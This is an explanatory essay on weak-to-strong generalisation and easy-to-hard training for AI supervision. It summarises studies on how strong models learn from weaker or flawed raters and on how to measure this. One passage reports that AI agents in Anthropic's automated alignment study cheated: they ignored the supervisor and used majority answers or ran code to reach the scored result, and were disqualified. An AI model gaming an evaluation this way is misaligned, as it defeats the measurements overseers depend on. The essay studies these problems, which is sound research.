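A developer who has run out of ways to improve her labels can still train on them and hope that the model turns out better than its raters. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, and outperforms the supervisor. Another option is easy-to-hard training, in which raters label only the questions they can judge and the developer relies on the model to apply what it learned to harder ones.

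### Measuring what a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the rater's place. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, which shows how well the student could have done.

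They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 74%, the score is (74 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.7. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. A score of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did no harm. Calculating the score requires correct labels, so a developer can use it only on questions that somebody can already answer.

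### What OpenAI found in 2023

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2. In chess, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, and almost none with the smallest supervisors. Chess students did better when the researchers used a series of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one.

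Results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to preference learning. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. Recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points if the student was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without data on which answers people had preferred. It reached 30% to 40% if the researchers also used the correct labels to choose when to stop training, which they called cheating. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

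They left open why reward models did so much worse. The "correct" labels in this task were also human choices, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict what ChatGPT's raters preferred, even where those raters were wrong.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A large language model has probably learned from its training text that jaw pain with a new headache can be a sign of giant cell arteritis, so its supervisor does not have to teach it this. The labels only have to indicate which of the properties the model can already detect in an answer, such as accuracy, length or warmth, it should use to judge the answer.

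Whether a model trained on weak labels learns to pick the better answer depends on the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. Random mistakes do little harm, because picking the better answer is still the rule that best predicts new labels.

Suppose that the supervisor gets 30 of 100 comparisons wrong, and that 20 of those mistakes are in comparisons about headaches, where it always picks the calmer answer and is always wrong. A student that always picks the better answer will agree with 70 of the labels. A student that picks the calmer answer on headaches and the better answer everywhere else will agree with 90, so training favours the second student, even though it is right only 80% of the time. If the ceiling is 100%, this student has recovered a third of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, but it is still wrong about every headache. The share of the gap recovered is calculated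 from average accuracy, so it can rise while the mistakes that raters share remain.

Burns and colleagues saw signs of both. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, apparently because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to imitate. But when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the reward modelling task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it learned the right concept and then the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, a student trained this way should copy its supervisor perfectly and so perform no better than it.

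A student trained on weak labels can also represent the right concept more clearly than its answers suggest. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to fit a probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. Before the student trained on weak labels, the probe was right 72% of the time. A new probe fitted afterwards was right 78% of the time, close to the 82% from training the whole model on correct labels.

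Burns and colleagues list several reasons why their results may be too optimistic. One is that human errors may be easier for a language model to imitate than a small model's errors, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and has had no comparable practice at predicting what small models get wrong. Another is that the students' original training data may have included material on many of the test questions, whereas nobody will have written down the answers to questions beyond human expertise. As a partial check, the researchers had an old image classifier supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without labels, and the student still did much better than its supervisor.

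### A theory of what weak labels do

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simplified reward model mathematically. An input is a list of d numbers, and the reward is a sum of parts, one for each task. Each part depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs:

reward(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + …

Learning a task means finding its weights, θ. The student's earlier training has narrowed the search for each task's θ to a region with s dimensions, where s is much smaller than d. The student then queries the supervisor on inputs that lie almost entirely in the region for one task.

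The researchers prove that the number of examples the student needs grows roughly as s^1.5 and does not depend on d. They also prove that the student retains what it learned about other tasks, as long as enough of its network is devoted to them. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the relevant parts of the network came close to the correct weights within 10,000 steps, and the network retained the other task. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels had not finished after 20 million steps, and it overwrote a related task.

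The student with the weak supervisor also got better-chosen inputs, and its training rule made the labels more informative by transforming them, so this result doesn't mean that weak labels are better than correct ones.

The theory supports the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge the student nearly has. But it assumes that the supervisor has almost the right weights, and it only guarantees that the student's error will be about as low as the supervisor's. The student outperforms the supervisor because it keeps its other abilities, not because it is more accurate on the task. If the supervisor had a misconception and had learned the wrong weights, the same process would presumably lead the student to learn them too.

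### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

If the student often knows better, the training can give some weight to its opinion. Burns and colleagues did this with a confidence loss, which replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, while the student gives it 20% and so picks B. With α at 0.5, the target for A is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 35%, so training favours B. On the language tasks, this method raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% when the difference in size between supervisor and student was largest. On some tasks it had little effect or hurt performance, and it reinforces the student's confident answers equally whether they are right or wrong.

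*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tries to tell these cases apart. The student is trained on questions with known answers to predict whether it knows the answer to other questions. When it puts the chance that it knows an answer above 80%, it learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows the results for a student with 14 billion parameters and a supervisor with 1.8 billion.

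| Test | Supervisor | Standard student | Selective student | Ceiling | Gap recovered, standard and selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 0.45 and 0.71 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 0.18 and 0.41 |
| Common sense about a text | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% | 0.21 and 0.45 |

The researchers report that the student model's ability to predict which questions it can answer correctly generalised to other subjects and to harder questions. This matters because a developer would have to train the model on settled medical cases and then rely on it for unsettled ones.

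Another approach is to use several supervisors and let the student learn how much to trust each. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested this with supervisors that had learned to judge which answers were helpful but then had to label which were harmless. A student trained on one supervisor's labels recovered 22% of the gap. Averaging three supervisors raised this to 41%, and learning how much weight to give each raised it to 59%. In most of the image tests the researchers examined, the student gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without being told which one that was.

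The supervisors in most of these experiments differed only in their random starting points, so they were probably much more alike than a doctor and a layperson. The student first learns from examples on which all the supervisors agree. This makes sense if they make different mistakes, but if they all wrongly think a headache is harmless, the student will learn that mistake first.

### Reward models on unfamiliar comparisons

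Most of these studies test students on the same kind of data they trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of comparisons and tested them on others. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with supervisors of 1 to 2 billion parameters and students of 8 billion.

One student learned from weak labels on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. It was right on 75.7% of new comparisons from that dataset, slightly better than its supervisor's 74.0%. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, it was right on only 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Testing the student only on HelpSteer3 would not have revealed this poor performance.

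Most of the shortfall came from the change of dataset rather than from weak labels. Averaged over all such transfers, students trained in the standard way fell 6.4 percentage points short of a model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. Students trained on correct labels from their original dataset still fell 5.2 points short, so the supervisor's mistakes accounted for only about 1.2 points. The datasets reflect different preferences, since people labelled some of them and GPT-4 rated the answers in another. A reward model that had learned the preferences in one dataset perfectly would therefore still mispredict some labels in another.

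Le and colleagues suspect that training on a narrow set of weak labels damages general knowledge that the student already had. Their remedy adds a penalty for changing the student's internal numbers:

loss = loss on weak labels + λ × average squared change in the internal numbers

The penalty cut the loss due to weak supervision from about 1.2 points to 0.2. The student that had scored 54.4% on Anthropic's comparisons rose to 61.2%, about the same as a student trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels. The penalty did not always help, and a student from another model family ended up 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on the same transfer.

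The study also shows that the percentage of the gap recovered can be misleading when the gap is small. In one case, the supervisor was right 71.05% of the time and the ceiling was 71.31%, so a student that reached 73.80% recovered more than 1,000% of the gap by gaining less than 3 percentage points.

### Claude searches for better methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using AI agents to try to improve weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four of the most promising published methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. Each had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents ran experiments, shared their findings on a forum and sent each idea to a server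 that returned its score. They recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

Anthropic then tried the agents' two best methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still double the human result. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. It had tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, so this does not show that the approach fails on larger models. The supervisor and student in the main experiment had only 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Anthropic says the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

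Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. Another, whose student was supposed to judge whether code was correct, found that it could run the code instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

The larger difficulty is that the server could score an idea only because it had the correct answers, and the agents used those scores to choose what to try next. The answers therefore guided the search, even though no single student had access to them. A developer whose raters cannot identify the best medical advice has no such server. She could borrow a method that had worked elsewhere, but the results on coding and on Claude Sonnet 4 leave it uncertain whether it would work for her.

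### Labelling only the easy questions

Easy-to-hard training avoids teaching a model its raters' mistakes, because the raters label only what they can judge. For example, they might label whether two common painkillers are safe to take together, and leave harder cases, such as a man with a headache and an aching jaw, out of the data.

A model trained on labels for easy questions has to work out what those labels have in common. On easy questions, the correct answer is also the answer most people would give and the one a rater would approve, so a model that learned any of these three rules would fit the labels perfectly. The rules give different answers only on the hard questions, where there are no labels to show which rule the developer meant.

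*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that models trained on easy questions made only limited gains on hard ones, and that these gains shrank as the difficulty gap grew. Training only on hard questions did not carry over well to easy ones either. These results conflict with some earlier studies, which had suggested that easy examples could be enough.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for conditions under which such methods fail. They trained a probe on an easy task, identifying the larger of two numbers, and used it to judge harder statements. They compared it with methods that use no labels. One of these looks for a direction in the model's activations that can be used to classify a claim and its opposite with confidence, one as true and the other as false.

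In one test, the model had to pick out the correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the researchers added a line saying that somebody agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In another test, which asked whether politicians' statements were true, the verdicts of nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The methods found whatever distinction was most prominent inside the model, which was not always truth.

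The researchers also mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. Every method gave roughly the same confidence for the opinions as for the mathematics. Easy-to-hard training did best in a test on harmful computer commands, where nearly all of the unlabelled examples were safe. It ranked a safe sequence of commands above a harmful one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model.

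Combining easy labels with the unsupervised methods, or combining many probes, helped in some cases but did not solve any of the problems reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods or fine-tune whole models, which might be more robust. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because developers would use these methods when they had no answers to check the results against.

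### Research that nobody can mark

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this problem is especially serious when AI systems do safety research. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe to release. Recognising a bus in a picture is also fuzzy, but it is easy to supervise.

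Training on reviewers' approval does not work for such tasks, because reviewers may approve wrong conclusions that they would have reached themselves. The AI system may also make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers do not think to look for. In one example, an agent writes a test for hidden scheming and saves it under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

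Scientists have often corrected their collective errors. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers of very capable AI cannot count on such corrections, because they might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only by releasing a dangerous system.

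A developer could instead train on a similar task that she can mark, which the researchers call a training proxy. Suppose she wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. She can't mark those designs reliably, but she can train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and check its predictions by running the tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict something else. She also can't reliably check whether its skill carries over to designing experiments, because that would require marking the designs.

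Even correct pieces of research can add up to a wrong conclusion, just as three articles based on one leaflet can make a rater too confident. If ten studies all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they would all fail if it were, the chance that all ten miss a dangerous flaw is at least 5%. Adding more studies that rely on the same assumption cannot lower the chance below that. Judging how far the studies depend on each other is another fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues think debate and related methods don't yet handle it well.

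### Testing on answers that are known elsewhere

A developer cannot directly measure how well a model generalises to questions nobody can mark, but she can still get evidence about it. As in sandwiching, she can use questions that experts can answer but her raters get wrong, keep the experts' answers out of training, and see what the model learns.

For example, laypeople could label thousands of comparisons about headaches, jaw pain and other symptoms that they tend to misjudge. The developer would train a model on these labels and then compare its choices with doctors' verdicts. This would show whether the model had copied the mistakes that laypeople share, which a score averaged over all questions would not show. Repeating the test in law, engineering and other fields would show which kinds of mistake models copy, and whether the problem gets worse as raters know less. Bowkis and colleagues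 propose tests of this kind, and also suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, so that the outcome is known but is not in the training data.

Such tests would be closer to the real problem than most existing ones, in which a small model stands in for the rater. Burns and colleagues suggested a similar check, with eight- or nine-year-olds supervising a modern model. They also list signs of good generalisation that can be checked without knowing the correct answers, such as consistency between related judgements and disagreement with wrong labels. Consistency alone is weak evidence, because a model that judges every statement by the statement's political slant can be perfectly consistent.

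Some fuzzy tasks may also need less generalisation than they seem to, because experts can judge the responses, although they have time to judge only a few. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments. A grader about as capable as the model being trained scored its work, and a much stronger model stood in for an expert with limited time. Training against the weak grader alone recovered 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on research plans. Regularly retraining the grader on fresh written criticism from the expert recovered all of it, using a third as many expert judgements for stories and a tenth as many for plans as training directly on the expert's scores.

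The measure of success was the expert's own score, so the method passes on the expert's mistakes. It applies good judgement more widely, but it doesn't help where nobody can judge well.

Anthropic's more ambitious answer is that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many checkable fields, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge work that is harder to check. This plan is reasonable if the methods keep working as the fields become harder to check. It is unclear whether they will, because the agents had mixed results outside the original chat tasks.

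How much a developer should rely on such evidence depends on what happens if it misleads her. If a chatbot misses giant cell arteritis, a hospital can discover this by following up the first few hundred patients the chatbot advises, and can then withdraw it, though some patients may lose their sight first. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a highly capable system is safe to release, she may not be able to correct the mistake.
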